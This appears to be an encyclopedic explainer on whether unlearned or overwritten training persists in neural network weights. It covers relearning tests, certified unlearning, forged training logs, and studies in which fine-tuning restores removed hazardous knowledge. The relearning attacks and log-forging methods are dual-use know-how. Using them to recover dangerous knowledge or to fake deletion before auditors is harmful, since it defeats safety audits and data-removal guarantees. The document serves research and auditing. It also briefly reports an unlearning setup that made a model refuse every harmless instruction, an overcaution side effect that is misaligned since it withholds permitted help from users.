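# Residual traces of removed or overwritten training in neural network weights

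## What counts as a trace of earlier training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training is the process that sets those numbers from examples. A developer may remove knowledge from a network on purpose, or train it on other material until it loses an old skill. A *trace* of earlier training is a property of the finished network that differs because of that training, even though the network no longer shows the behaviour that training produced. Traces matter when a company claims that its model no longer holds dangerous technical knowledge or a person's private data, because anyone relying on that claim needs to know whether the material is still in the network even if it no longer appears in the answers.

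### Weights, activations and training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network as layers of connected processing units, called neurons. Each connection has a strength, called its *weight*. When the network processes an input, each neuron produces a number, called its *activation*. Activations change with each input, but weights stay the same until someone trains the network again, so any lasting trace of earlier training must be in the weights.

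Most training works by *gradient descent*. The loss is a single number that measures the network's mistakes on some examples. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Language models first learn to predict text through pretraining on billions or trillions of examples. *Fine-tuning* trains such a model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, usually by the same procedure. Gradient descent adjusts existing weights and has no separate operation for deleting something. It leaves a weight alone once changing it no longer lowers the loss.

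### Four ways a learned behaviour disappears

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on chosen data or knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested quite different methods: one runs gradient descent backwards on the unwanted facts, one disturbs the model's activations when those facts come up, and one trains the model on wrong answers.

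Suppression by fine-tuning has a more modest aim, such as getting a model to refuse certain requests. According to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), such training discourages a model from using unwanted abilities on common inputs but leaves the abilities in place.

Overwriting can happen unintentionally. Later training on other material changes weights that an old task relied on, and performance on the old task falls.

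In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and then, sometimes long afterwards, changes to a solution that also works on examples it has never seen. Unlike in the other cases, its answers to the training examples stay correct throughout. The network stops relying on memorized answers and no longer makes the mistakes on new examples that came with that reliance.

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on unlearning. The *forget set* is the training data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* is the rest, whose influence should stay. A *never-trained control* is a model trained in the same way but without the forget set. It is the natural standard of comparison, but it is rarely available for large models because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report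 2026*.

### Why a low score settles little

Methods called "unlearning" can produce *suppression*, *erasure*, or something in between. Suppression leaves the knowledge in the weights but stops the model from expressing it. Erasure leaves nothing that makes the knowledge easier to recover than to learn from scratch. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places the weakening of internal representations between the two. It classes most gradient-based methods as suppression and reports no existing method that reliably matches retraining without the forget set.

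A low score on questions about the forget set fits erasure and suppression equally well, because the test measures only what the model produces for particular prompts, and a model can fail to produce an answer it still has for many reasons. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) demonstrates one of them. Its test questions included a request for the full name of a fictitious author born in Kuwait City on a given date. Unlearning mostly removed a sentence pattern, leaving the model much less able to begin an answer. When the experimenters supplied the opening of the answer, up to the point where the name should come, the model still produced the right names, at a leakage rate of about 0.9, at every stage of the unlearning.

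Harder questions can expose cases like this, but no list of questions is complete, and one failed attempt to extract a fact does not show that the next would fail too. Two models that agree on every question in a test have a *behavioural match* on that test, but they may differ on other inputs. Even a match on all possible inputs would not be enough, as the example of a very small network shows.

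### A network with two weights

A network that multiplies its input *x* by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b* outputs *a·b·x*. Two such networks, one with (*a*, *b*) = (2, 0) and the other with (0.01, 0), both output zero for every input, so no input can distinguish them.

If we now train both networks for one step towards the target *y* = *x*, with loss ½(*ab* − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.1, *a* does not move, because its gradient, (*ab* − 1)·*b*, is zero when *b* is zero. The gradient for *b* is (*ab* − 1)·*a*, which is −2 in the network that started at (2, 0) and −0.01 in the one that started at (0.01, 0). The step moves *b* from 0 to 0.2 in the first network and to 0.001 in the second, so the product *ab* becomes 0.4 in the first and 0.00001 in the second. With further training, the product passes 0.9 at the fifth step in the first network and at the sixty-sixth in the second.

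A network could reach the weights (2, 0) by learning *y* = *x* with the weights (2, 0.5) and then having *b* set to zero. (Training it towards zero output in very small steps would end near (1.94, 0) instead.) Its outputs would no longer show the earlier training, but the large value of *a* would still speed up relearning. Something similar seems to happen in less artificial networks. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that erasing a logical clause from small networks often left the weights close to their earlier values. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could then bring the erased one back, with the weights moving along the line of the original erasure more consistently than random drift would explain.

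### Savings

Long before neural networks existed, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used the speed of relearning to measure what remains of earlier learning. In *Memory* (1885), he wanted to study "hidden but yet existent dispositions", which a person cannot report. In 1879–80 he memorized series of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without error, waited, and then learned the same series again to the same standard. Relearning took about a third less work after a day, and still a fifth less after a month, when he could no longer recite the series. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports similar results from one subject who spent 70 hours on the task.

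This reduction is called *savings*. If first learning takes *L* steps or seconds and relearning takes *Lₜ*, savings are (*L* − *Lₜ*)/*L*. The value is 0 if relearning takes just as long, 0.5 if it takes half the time, and 1 if nothing needs relearning. If the network at (0.01, 0) is the first-time learner and the one at (2, 0) is the relearner, savings are (66 − 5)/66, or about 0.92.

A savings figure for a network means little without the standard of performance used to measure it. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, prove that savings do not depend on how far the first learning went, provided that memory strength grows in proportion to learning time. Gradient descent does not guarantee proportional growth. In the two-weight network, the product rises slowly from 0.00001, accelerates and then levels off. If the standard is 0.4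 instead of 0.9, relearning takes 1 step against 54 for the first learning, and savings rise to 0.98.

Murre and Chessa also mention an old complaint about the method, that people get better at learning syllables in general. The same complaint applies more strongly to the network at (2, 0). One step towards *y* = −*x*, which the network never learned, takes the product to −0.4, exactly as fast as the step towards *y* = *x*, because the large weight speeds up learning of any slope. Fast relearning on its own can thus reflect a network that learns everything quickly, and an experimenter who wants to attribute it to memory has to show that the network learns unrelated material more slowly.

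A *relearning test* applies this to models in use by fine-tuning the model further and checking whether the removed knowledge returns faster, or more widely, than the new data alone can explain. Lee and colleagues ran what is in effect a full-size version of the two-weight example. They trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a control on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's outputs until the two agreed almost perfectly, and trained both on the same Korean data. The bilingual model learned Korean much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned it about as slowly as the control. All three models had nearly the same outputs before the Korean training, which leaves the weights they started from as the explanation for the difference.

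### What an examiner can get at

An examiner looking for traces depends on the access the model's owner allows. The two-weight networks show what each of the four relevant kinds of access would reveal.

| The examiner has | What that permits | Result for (2, 0) and for (0.01, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text outputs | Putting questions and comparing the answers | 0 and 0, for every input |
| Activations | Reading intermediate values for chosen inputs | 2*x* and 0.01*x* after the first weight |
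| Weights | Comparing the numbers themselves | *a* = 2 and *a* = 0.01 |
| Permission to fine-tune | Measuring the speed of relearning | *ab* = 0.4 and *ab* = 0.00001 after one step |

Auditors usually distinguish black-box access (outputs only), grey-box access (some internal information) and white-box access (everything, including weights). These categories do not match the rows of the table exactly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts fine-tuning as a white-box technique. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on an examiner's own data as grey-box access, since a company can offer it through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. Casper and colleagues call much the same arrangement "de facto white-box"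 access. It lets examiners run relearning tests without the owner handing over the model. However, the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, and that access covers only the one row of the table where the two networks look the same.

More access to a model helps but does not guarantee an answer. Deeb and Roger point out that simple classifiers trained on activations fail to find the missing knowledge in models treated with the method that disturbs activations, although carefully built prompts can still extract it.

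The examiner also needs a model to compare with. The model before unlearning shows what changed. A control never trained on the knowledge shows what a model without it would look like and how long it would take to learn it. Without either, an examiner who finds that the knowledge came back after 200 steps of fine-tuning cannot tell whether 200 is few or many. This is Deeb and Roger's main objection to relearning time as a measure.

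Deeb and Roger split the removed facts into two groups that give no clue to each other, fine-tune the model on one group and test it on the other. Since the fine-tuning data does not contain the tested answers, correct answers must come from what was already in the weights. For facts from pretraining, accuracy on the tested group returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. The inference depends on the two groups being independent. Deeb and Roger checked this for a set of invented birthdays, and a model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on the multiple-choice test after the same fine-tuning. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses a looser version of the test, with paragraphs about the removed topic that leave out the direct answers, so there is a greater risk that a model works out an answer from related text.

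### Three questions about two models

People who look for traces ask three questions that are easy to run together.

The weights of the two models nearly always differ, so a difference alone is very weak evidence of earlier training. Two training runs on identical data end with different weights if they start from different random numbers. Some differences have no consequences. For example, the network (−2, 0) gives the same outputs as (2, 0) and relearns at the same speed.

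Comparing one pair of models is not enough to show that a difference between them comes from their training history, because the examiner also has to know how much models with the same history vary. Deeb and Roger use the example of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a model has completely lost this fact, its weights should not differ predictably depending on which year is correct, though they may still differ by chance. A negative result is also ambiguous, because earlier training may leave no trace. If the network at (0.01, 0) learns *y* = *x* and then goes back to zero output, all in vanishingly small steps, it returns to (0.01, 0), and no examination could show that it had ever learned anything.

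An *attributable trace* shows which training history a network had, not only that two networks differ. The weights (2, 0) are not an attributable trace, because they could be what remains of a network that had learned *y* = *x* with weights (2, 0.5) or *y* = 3*x* with weights (2, 1.5), or they could be a starting point that nobody ever trained. A trace can also identify only part of the history. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) deals with signs of unlearning in a model's outputs and activations, and such signs can identify the procedure without recovering any of the removed material.

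An investigator's progress on the third question depends heavily on which records are available. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document store, a model update or something else. The company that built the model has its weights, saved earlier versions and training data, so it can test directly whether the data was poisoned. The firm that deployed the assistant has logs and prompts. An outside regulator has only the outputs, and can draw a conclusion about the same event with much less confidence.

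## When theory says training history can persist or vanish

For very simple networks, a short calculation shows exactly how much of an earlier task stays in the weights.

### Directions that later training leaves alone

*Linear regression* multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results, so with two inputs the output is *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂*. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input (*x₁*, *x₂*), so each step of gradient descent moves the weights parallel to the input. Training on several examples can move the weights only in combinations of those inputs' directions, called the *span* of the data. A network with more weights than examples has some directions outside the span, and new training leaves anything earlier training stored there unchanged.

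Suppose a linear network's two weights start at (0, 0), and it learns to output 2 for the input (1, 1), which moves the weights to (1, 1). It then learns to output 0 for the input (1, 0), which changes only the first weight and leaves the weights at (0, 1). A control network trained only on the second task also starts at (0, 0), where it already gives the right answer, so its weights don't change. Both networks now output 0 for (1, 0), but for the old input (1, 1), the network that learned both tasks outputs 1 and the control outputs 0.

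The leftover also shortens relearning. If both networks now train on the old task with a learning rate of 0.1, each step cuts the error by a fifth. The network at (0, 1) starts with an error of 1 and gets below 0.1 after 11 steps. The control starts with an error of 2 and needs 14, so savings are 3/14, or about 0.21. Earlier training gives a linear network a head start but never makes it learn faster. In the network that multiplies by *a* and then by *b*, the large leftover weight did speed up the learning itself.

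How much of the old output survives depends on the angle between the old input and the new one. Half survives at 45 degrees, as here, and all of it would survive at 90 degrees. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are so close to perpendicular that, on average, only a thousandth of the old output would be lost. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) proves more generally that, in its linear model, the drop in performance on the old task becomes arbitrarily small as the ratio of weights to data grows. Large networks have many weights, so old training can survive in them by default.

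Repeating old tasks makes networks with different training histories behave alike sooner than it makes their weights alike. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) studied a linear network trained on *k* cycles through *T* tasks in *d* dimensions. They proved that its forgetting is at most *T*² times the smaller of 1/√*k* and *d*/*k*. But its weights can converge arbitrarily slowly to the solution that fits all the tasks.

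Unlearning can even widen the gap between two networks with different training histories. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) consider two linear networks that learn the same two datasets in opposite orders and end at different weights. Both then run gradient ascent on the same forget set. The part of their weight difference outside the span of the forget set stays the same, while the part inside it grows by a constant factor at each step. With a forget input of (1, 0) and a growth of 10% per step, a gap of 0.01 in the first weight becomes 1.17 after 50 steps. The two networks cannot both end up close to the same retrained model, so a procedure that ignores the order of training must fail for at least one of them.

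This proof covers only methods that use gradients on the forget set alone, not those that also train on the retain set. Yu and colleagues found a similar divergence within a few steps in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which suggests that the effect does not depend on the network being linear.

### Weight decay and convex losses

Many training procedures include *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. If η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay, each step multiplies the weights by (1 − ηλ) and then applies the usual gradient. Training on the current data does not restore a component outside the data's span, so a fraction (1 − ηλ)*ᵗ* of it is left after *t* steps. With a factor of 0.999, that is about 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000. For the old input, the network at (0, 1) would then output about 0.37 after 1,000 steps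 and 0.00005 after 10,000, while the control would output 0.

How quickly weight decay removes the leftover depends heavily on the settings. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, each step multiplies the leftover by 0.99999, so 1,000 steps remove only about 1% of it. Weight decay can therefore erase a trace over a long training run but barely reduce it during a short round of fine-tuning.

Weight decay has the same effect as adding a penalty of ½λ(*w₁*² + *w₂*²) to the loss. The penalty makes the loss *strictly convex*, meaning that its graph between any two points lies strictly below the straight line joining them. A strictly convex loss cannot have two minima, because the loss halfway between them would be lower. Gradient descent in small enough steps therefore approaches the same weights from every starting point, whatever the network learned before. In the example those weights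 are (0, 0), which the control already has. Extra data can have the same effect without weight decay. If the network must also output 0 for the input (0, 1), only the weights (0, 0) fit all the data.

### Where the calculation fails for deep networks

Most of this reasoning already fails for the network that outputs *a·b·x*, which is about the smallest deep network there is. In linear regression the direction of a step depends only on the data, but here the gradient for each weight contains the other weight, so the direction also changes as the weights change. There is no fixed set of directions that training cannot change, so later training may or may not overwrite what an earlier task left in the weights.

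Some traces persist less obviously, in a combination of weights. When the training steps are very small, each one changes *a*² and *b*² by the same amount, so *a*² − *b*² stays the same whatever the network is learning. This is why training the weights (2, 0.5) towards zero output ends near (1.94, 0), where *a*² − *b*² is still about 3.75.

Weight decay does wear down *a*² − *b*², but it does not remove everything. The gradient of the current task pushes back on any weight that the task needs. A network that learns *y* = *x* with weight decay settles at *a* = *b* = √(1 − λ) or at *a* = *b* = −√(1 − λ), depending on where it began, and no amount of further training of this kind changes the sign. Here the sign makes no difference to the outputs. In a larger network, old features that happen to help with the new task could survive in the same way. (Small networks that learn modular arithmetic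 are the usual place to test what weight decay removes.)

The same network shows why strict convexity is an unrealistic assumption. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit *y* = *x* perfectly, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is ½. A convex function cannot rise between two of its minima. Deep networks generally have many minima, and training history can determine which one a network reaches.

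### What it means to be indistinguishable from retraining

Since retraining itself gives different weights from run to run, the usual definition of successful unlearning compares probabilities instead of demanding one particular set of weights. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, give a version in which, for every forget set and every set *S* of possible finished models,

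P(unlearned ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained ∈ *S*) + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. The number ε limits how much more likely unlearning is than retraining to produce a model of any given kind, and δ is a small allowance on top. If both are zero, the two procedures produce exactly the same models with the same probabilities. The "retrained" model may come from any reference procedure that uses only the retain set.

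The definition puts a ceiling on every detector. A detector is a rule that labels some finished models "unlearned" and the rest "retrained". If *S* is the set of models that it labels "unlearned", then P(unlearned ∈ *S*) is its true-positive rate and P(retrained ∈ *S*) its false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of retrained models can correctly flag at most 1.105 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 1.11%, of unlearned ones. An examiner who started with even odds would be only about 52.5% sure that a flagged model was unlearned. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At the same false-positive rate, the ceiling is 2.7% for ε = 1 and 20% for ε = 3. For ε = 5, the formula gives a value above 100%, so it sets no limit.

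The same ceiling applies to relearning tests. A relearning test starts from the model's weights, trains on additional data, and counts steps. The data and any random numbers used have nothing to do with the model's history, so that history can affect the count only through the starting weights. Two networks with identical weights must therefore have the same relearning times, apart from chance. If two histories lead to nearly the same distribution of weights, no calculation on the weights can distinguish the histories more reliably than the difference between those distributions allows. This is the data-processing inequality. A relearning test can still be very useful, because it can reveal a difference in the weights that is otherwise hard to see. In the linear example, it turned a difference of 1 in the second weight into a head start of three steps.

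Evidence from outside the weights can reveal more than the weights alone. An examiner who also has the model from before the unlearning can compare the two, and a guarantee about only the unlearned model does not cover that comparison. *Forget Unlearning* describes another case, in which people decide whether to delete their data after seeing a published model. Suppose Bea deletes her record only if the model reveals that Al's was in the training data. She deletes hers, Al then deletes his, and the company retrains from scratch. The absence of Bea's record still shows that Al's was once there.

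A low ε also does not guarantee safety. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of an image generator that produced pictures of SpongeBob although its carefully licensed training data contained none. A model retrained without an image may still produce something very like it, and so may an unlearned model that matches the retrained one. The paper instead recommends separate lines of research, one on controlling what a model produces and the other on protecting its weights against attempts to reconstruct training data. This is a sound objection to indistinguishability as a goal for developers, but indistinguishability still works as a definition of having no trace, since a model can produce unwanted material for reasons unrelated to having seen it.

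### Certified unlearning

An algorithm that discarded the model and returned a fixed, untrained network would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, so the difficulty is satisfying it while keeping the model useful. *Certified unlearning* algorithms come with a proof that they meet the definition for some ε and δ. A common approach is to shrink the leftover difference and add random noise to mask what remains.

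In the linear example, suppose the leftover of 1 in the second weight is multiplied by 0.999 at each of 10,000 steps, which shrinks it to 0.000045, and both networks then receive random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The best possible detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch about 1.13% of the unlearned networks. After only 1,000 steps, the leftover is still 0.37, and the same protection would require noise with a standard deviation of about 8, which is far larger than the weights and would ruin anything the network had learned.

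According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, most certified unlearning algorithms need a convex loss or a single minimum, which rules out ordinary deep networks. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) avoids that requirement by fine-tuning on the retain set with added noise. Because this fine-tuning doesn't use the forget set, each noisy step can only make the old data harder to detect. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, report that noisy fine-tuning severely damages accuracy in practice. They instead divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block per step, which keeps the same (ε, δ) guarantee and prevented the accuracy collapse on image-classification benchmarks.

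Another approach is to go back to an earlier saved version of the model and continue training without the forget set. Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, prove guarantees for this "rewind-to-delete" method, and for continuing to train on the retained data without rewinding, under both convex and non-convex losses. They note that the second method has been widely used as "fine-tuning" without a theoretical basis for non-convex losses.

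Sarmasarkar and colleagues built a test that can catch false claims. In each run, they train a model on the retain set plus a random half of a set of candidate batches, unlearn that half, and then try to guess from the unlearned model which batches were used. Random guessing would get half of them right. If the guesses are reliably better than that over many runs, the true ε must be above a value that can be calculated from the results. On image and text data, this value was very small for certified methods such as rewind-to-delete. For methods without a proof, including gradient ascent and plain fine-tuning on the retain set, it was often above 50 or 60. At ε = 50, e^ε is about 5 × 10²¹, so meeting the definition guarantees essentially nothing. A small value doesn't confirm a claim, because it may only mean that the guesser was weak. The guesser also gets information that few outside examiners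 would have, including the starting weights and the order of the training data.

Unlearning is sometimes difficult because the model retains too little of its training history. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) considers algorithms that are given only the trained model and the forget set. Suppose a model stores only the average of its data. The datasets {0, 6} and {1, 2, 6} both give 3. After 6 is deleted, retraining gives 0 for the first dataset and 1.5 for the second, but an algorithm given only the 3 and the 6 cannot determine which is right. The paper proves a general version of this result for learners whose models are nearly the same for many datasets. A learner that stores its whole training set in the model avoids the problem, but such a model is a poor candidate for leaving no trace.

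### Forged histories

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a company can't use a model's weights to prove it has deleted someone's data, because different datasets can lead to the same weights. In the linear example, the weights (0, 1) could come from learning both tasks in turn or from learning the single task of outputting 1 for the input (0, 1).

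Their argument also covers the full training log, which lists every intermediate version of the weights and the batch of examples used to reach the next one. A verifier recomputes each step and accepts the log if the results match within a small tolerance. To *forge* a log, the company keeps all the weights and replaces each batch that contains the deleted example with another that produces almost the same step. In linear regression, a single step is easy to forge. With weights at (0, 0) and a learning rate of 0.1, the example (1, 1) → 2 moves the weights to (0.2, 0.2), and so does (2, 2) → 1, although no linear network can fit both examples. The final model is unchanged but now has a valid log without the deleted example, so the company has unlearned that example under a definition that requires only that the weights could have arisen without it.

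Large batches make forging easier. The step from a batch is the average of the steps its examples would each give alone, and averages over large batches from the same source lie close to the overall mean. If individual steps have variance σ², the chance that the step from a batch of size *b* is further than τ from the mean is at most σ²/(*b*τ²). Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that, for any tolerance above zero, the probability of a successful forgery approaches 1 as the batches grow. In practice, they sampled many batches without the deleted example and picked the one whose step was closest to the original. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000, this reproduced a step to within about 10⁻⁶. They conclude that there is "no universally verifiable unlearning property of the weights" and that an auditor has to check the procedure that produced the weights.

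Critics accept that different data can produce similar training steps but deny that similarity is enough. Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give conditions under which no other data could have produced exactly the same step. A verifier can check these conditions efficiently on actual training runs, and they held at every point sampled, including points that would have counted as forgeable under the earlier method. The disagreement is over how much error to tolerate. Baluta and colleagues also found that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably.

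Demanding an exact match is not always realistic, since honest recomputation also produces small errors. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that, for a digit-recognition network, repeating a step on the same graphics processor usually changed the result by about 10⁻⁸, and on a different processor by about 10⁻⁷. When a forger had to replace every example in a batch, existing attacks produced errors at least 10,000 times the honest error in the two more precise number formats tested, and about 100 times in the less precise bfloat16 format. The attacks came closest when only one example in a batch of 100 needed replacing, where their error in bfloat16 was sometimes no larger than the honest one.

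These results favour the critics when the verifier has the whole log and knows the hardware. Choosing a tolerance is still difficult, however. Using the setting that makes calculations repeatable on one processor, Suliman and colleagues saw no error on the same processor but an error of about 10⁻⁶ on a different one. A verifier who loosened the tolerance enough to accept that honest run would also accept errors as large as the smallest in the original forging experiments.

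In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) show that the volume of data points that could forge a step to within τ is at most a constant times τ^((*d* − *r*)/2), where *d* is the number of values in a data point and *r* is 2 for linear regression. With *d* = 10 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 10⁻⁸ times that constant. They infer that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical tests could expose. This inference is weaker than the bound, because a forger does not draw one point at random. Thudi and colleagues, for example, searched through ordinary training examples and had large batches to average over.

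These replies all rely on a record of the steps, so none of them lets a company prove deletion from the finished weights alone. Traces can still be useful evidence despite the forging argument, which shows only that a history without the deleted data is possible. A detector estimates how probable the weights would be under each history. If retraining would almost never produce weights like these, an examiner has good reason to doubt that the company retrained, even if someone could construct a dataset that leads to them.

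Proof of deletion therefore has to come from checking the procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. It also includes defences against two known forging attacks. Thudi and colleagues had already pointed out that verified computation is limited because a company can compute honestly on a forged batch. The verifier therefore also needs to know where the data came from.

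## Fine-tuning experiments on unlearned language models

Few outsiders can inspect how a language model was made, but anyone who has its weights, or permission to fine-tune it, can run a relearning test. Since 2024, researchers have run many such tests on unlearned models, and the removed knowledge came back in most of the tests.

### Two ways to unlearn

The tests mostly use the same few unlearning methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ones, one that changes a model's activations and one that changes its outputs.

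*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents every token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The developer draws one random vector *u* at the start. For text from the forget set, training then reduces

Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖²,

where *h*(*t*) is the vector for token *t* at a chosen layer, the sum runs over the tokens, and *c* sets the length of the target. A second term penalizes changes to the vectors for retain-set text. After enough training, the chosen layer passes on nearly the same noise for every forget-set text, and the later layers have little to work with.

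The random vector has to stay the same throughout training. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a close variant, in which the target is the original activation plus a random vector. It measured forgetting with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. With one fixed vector, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, which is about chance. With a new vector at every step, it fell only to 53.1%. Random vectors in so many dimensions point in unrelated directions and average out to almost zero, so the average target was nearly the original activation and training had no consistent direction in which to move the activations.

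The unlearning target can be chosen rather than random, but a chosen target can have side effects outside the forget set. When Dang and colleagues used a direction associated with refusing requests as the target, a Llama 3 model's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 3.8% to 100%.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) changes outputs. It derives from a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO leaves out the preferred answer and treats every text in the forget set as rejected. Let *r* be the probability that the current model gives to a text, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss for that text is

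(2/β) · log(1 + *r*^β),

where β is a setting, and it falls as the text becomes less probable. Gradient ascent also makes the text less probable, but it pushes the log-probability down with the same force at every step. NPO multiplies that force by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). The factor is 1 at the start, when *r* = 1. With β = 1, it is about 0.02 once the text has become 100 times less probable, so NPO almost stops there, while gradient ascent carries on and eventually ruins the model.

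The RMU loss is small once the activations at one layer are close to the target, and the NPO loss is small once the network assigns the text a low probability. A network could meet either condition with the connections that stored the facts still largely intact, so neither loss measures what the weights contain.

### Testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning

Two studies from 2024 established the tests that later work builds on. The stricter test, by Deeb and Roger, measures whether a model recovers removed facts that were left out of the fine-tuning. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and divided facts from its pretraining into five independent groups of 157. They made the model unlearn all five groups using plain-text statements, at a strength that reduced accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. They then fine-tuned it on four of the groups, rewritten as multiple-choice questions,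 and tested it on the fifth. The *recovery rate* is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group divided by the original model's accuracy on that group after the same fine-tuning.

The facts came from three sources: the dates of 20th-century events, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and MMLU, an exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. For MMLU the groups were whole subject areas, so the experiment tested whether fine-tuning on some fields would restore knowledge of another. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* highlights one case in which fine-tuning on unrelated fields such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions.

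The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three sources and all three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options scores 25%. If the original model scored 70%, an unlearned model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of about 36%. A model that recovered to 61.6% would have a recovery rate of 88%, but would have regained only 81% of the original's accuracy above guessing.

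Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the event dates so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, and fine-tuning still recovered the dates. They also tested the RMU model that the method's inventors had released, and fine-tuning restored most of its lost accuracy.

Deeb and Roger built a model to check whether the test for hidden knowledge succeeds when the knowledge is certainly present. They taught the model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the first half still held them all. They also had the model keep other invented birthdays, so that it could not just stop answering birthday questions. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays dropped to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of them quickly brought it back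 to 83%.

A failure to recover knowledge is harder to interpret than a success. Deeb and Roger expect their test would miss knowledge if unlearning had hidden each fact in a separate part of the network, because undoing the change for one fact would not help recover the others.

### Facts that a model learned late

The main experiment, in which unlearning could change all the layers, also used invented birthdays as a fourth source, but the results were different. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35%. If the model knew nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, those rates are close to the never-trained control's score of 31.2%, so by this test the two methods left little or no trace of the birthdays.

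Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, whereas facts from pretraining lie deeper. The half-frozen model fits this explanation. It had also learned its birthdays by fine-tuning, but the gradient-based method only hid them because it could not update the layers that held them. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different retain sets, and Deeb and Roger tried only one set of fine-tuned facts.

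TOFU, one of the most widely used unlearning benchmarks, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, so a model has to learn the material by fine-tuning before it can unlearn it. Because the authors are invented, experimenters can be confident that the model didn't learn about them elsewhere in its training. But developers of real systems usually want to remove something learned in pretraining, and a method that erases recently learned facts may only hide older ones. Good results on TOFU are therefore weak evidence that a method erases knowledge, though failing even this test is strong evidence against it.

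### Fine-tuning on loosely related text

The other 2024 study, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* by Hu, Fu and colleagues, tested whether an attacker could restore removed knowledge using freely available material. They fine-tuned unlearned models on text that was related to the removed material but did not contain the answers to the test questions, a method they called *benign relearning*.

One experiment on the TOFU benchmark used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn information about ten fictitious authors, then fine-tuned it on questions that never mentioned one chosen book by each author. The model had to produce the missing title. A second experiment removed a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, then fine-tuned it on passages with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" cut. The model had to produce her name. In both experiments, the model succeeded more than 70% of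 the time after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning.

Success on the book titles fell after 40 steps of fine-tuning, regardless of how long the unlearning had lasted. The new training may have started to overwrite what was left of the old. Testing the model only at the end of a long run would have underestimated how much it still held after unlearning.

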